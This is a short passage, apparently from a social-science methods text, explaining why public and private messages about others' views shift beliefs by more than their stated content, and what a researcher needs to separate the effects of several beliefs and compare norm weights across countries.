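A belief can rise by more than $1 because the recipient knows that earlier participants partly relied on a shared starting view. An average that is $1 higher therefore implies that their private impressions were more than $1 higher. People rely on the starting view even more when they guess what others think, so the second kind of message has a larger effect. A public message has a larger effect than a private one because each recipient expects the others to change their minds too. These figures come from Lin's assumptions, not from an experiment, but they show why the content of a message is a poor substitute for measuring what people believe afterwards.

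A randomly assigned message may still change more than one belief. To separate the effects of those beliefs, the researcher needs at least as many kinds of message as beliefs. She also still lacks a common scale for comparing norm weights between countries, because she measures the change in belief with the same ratings.
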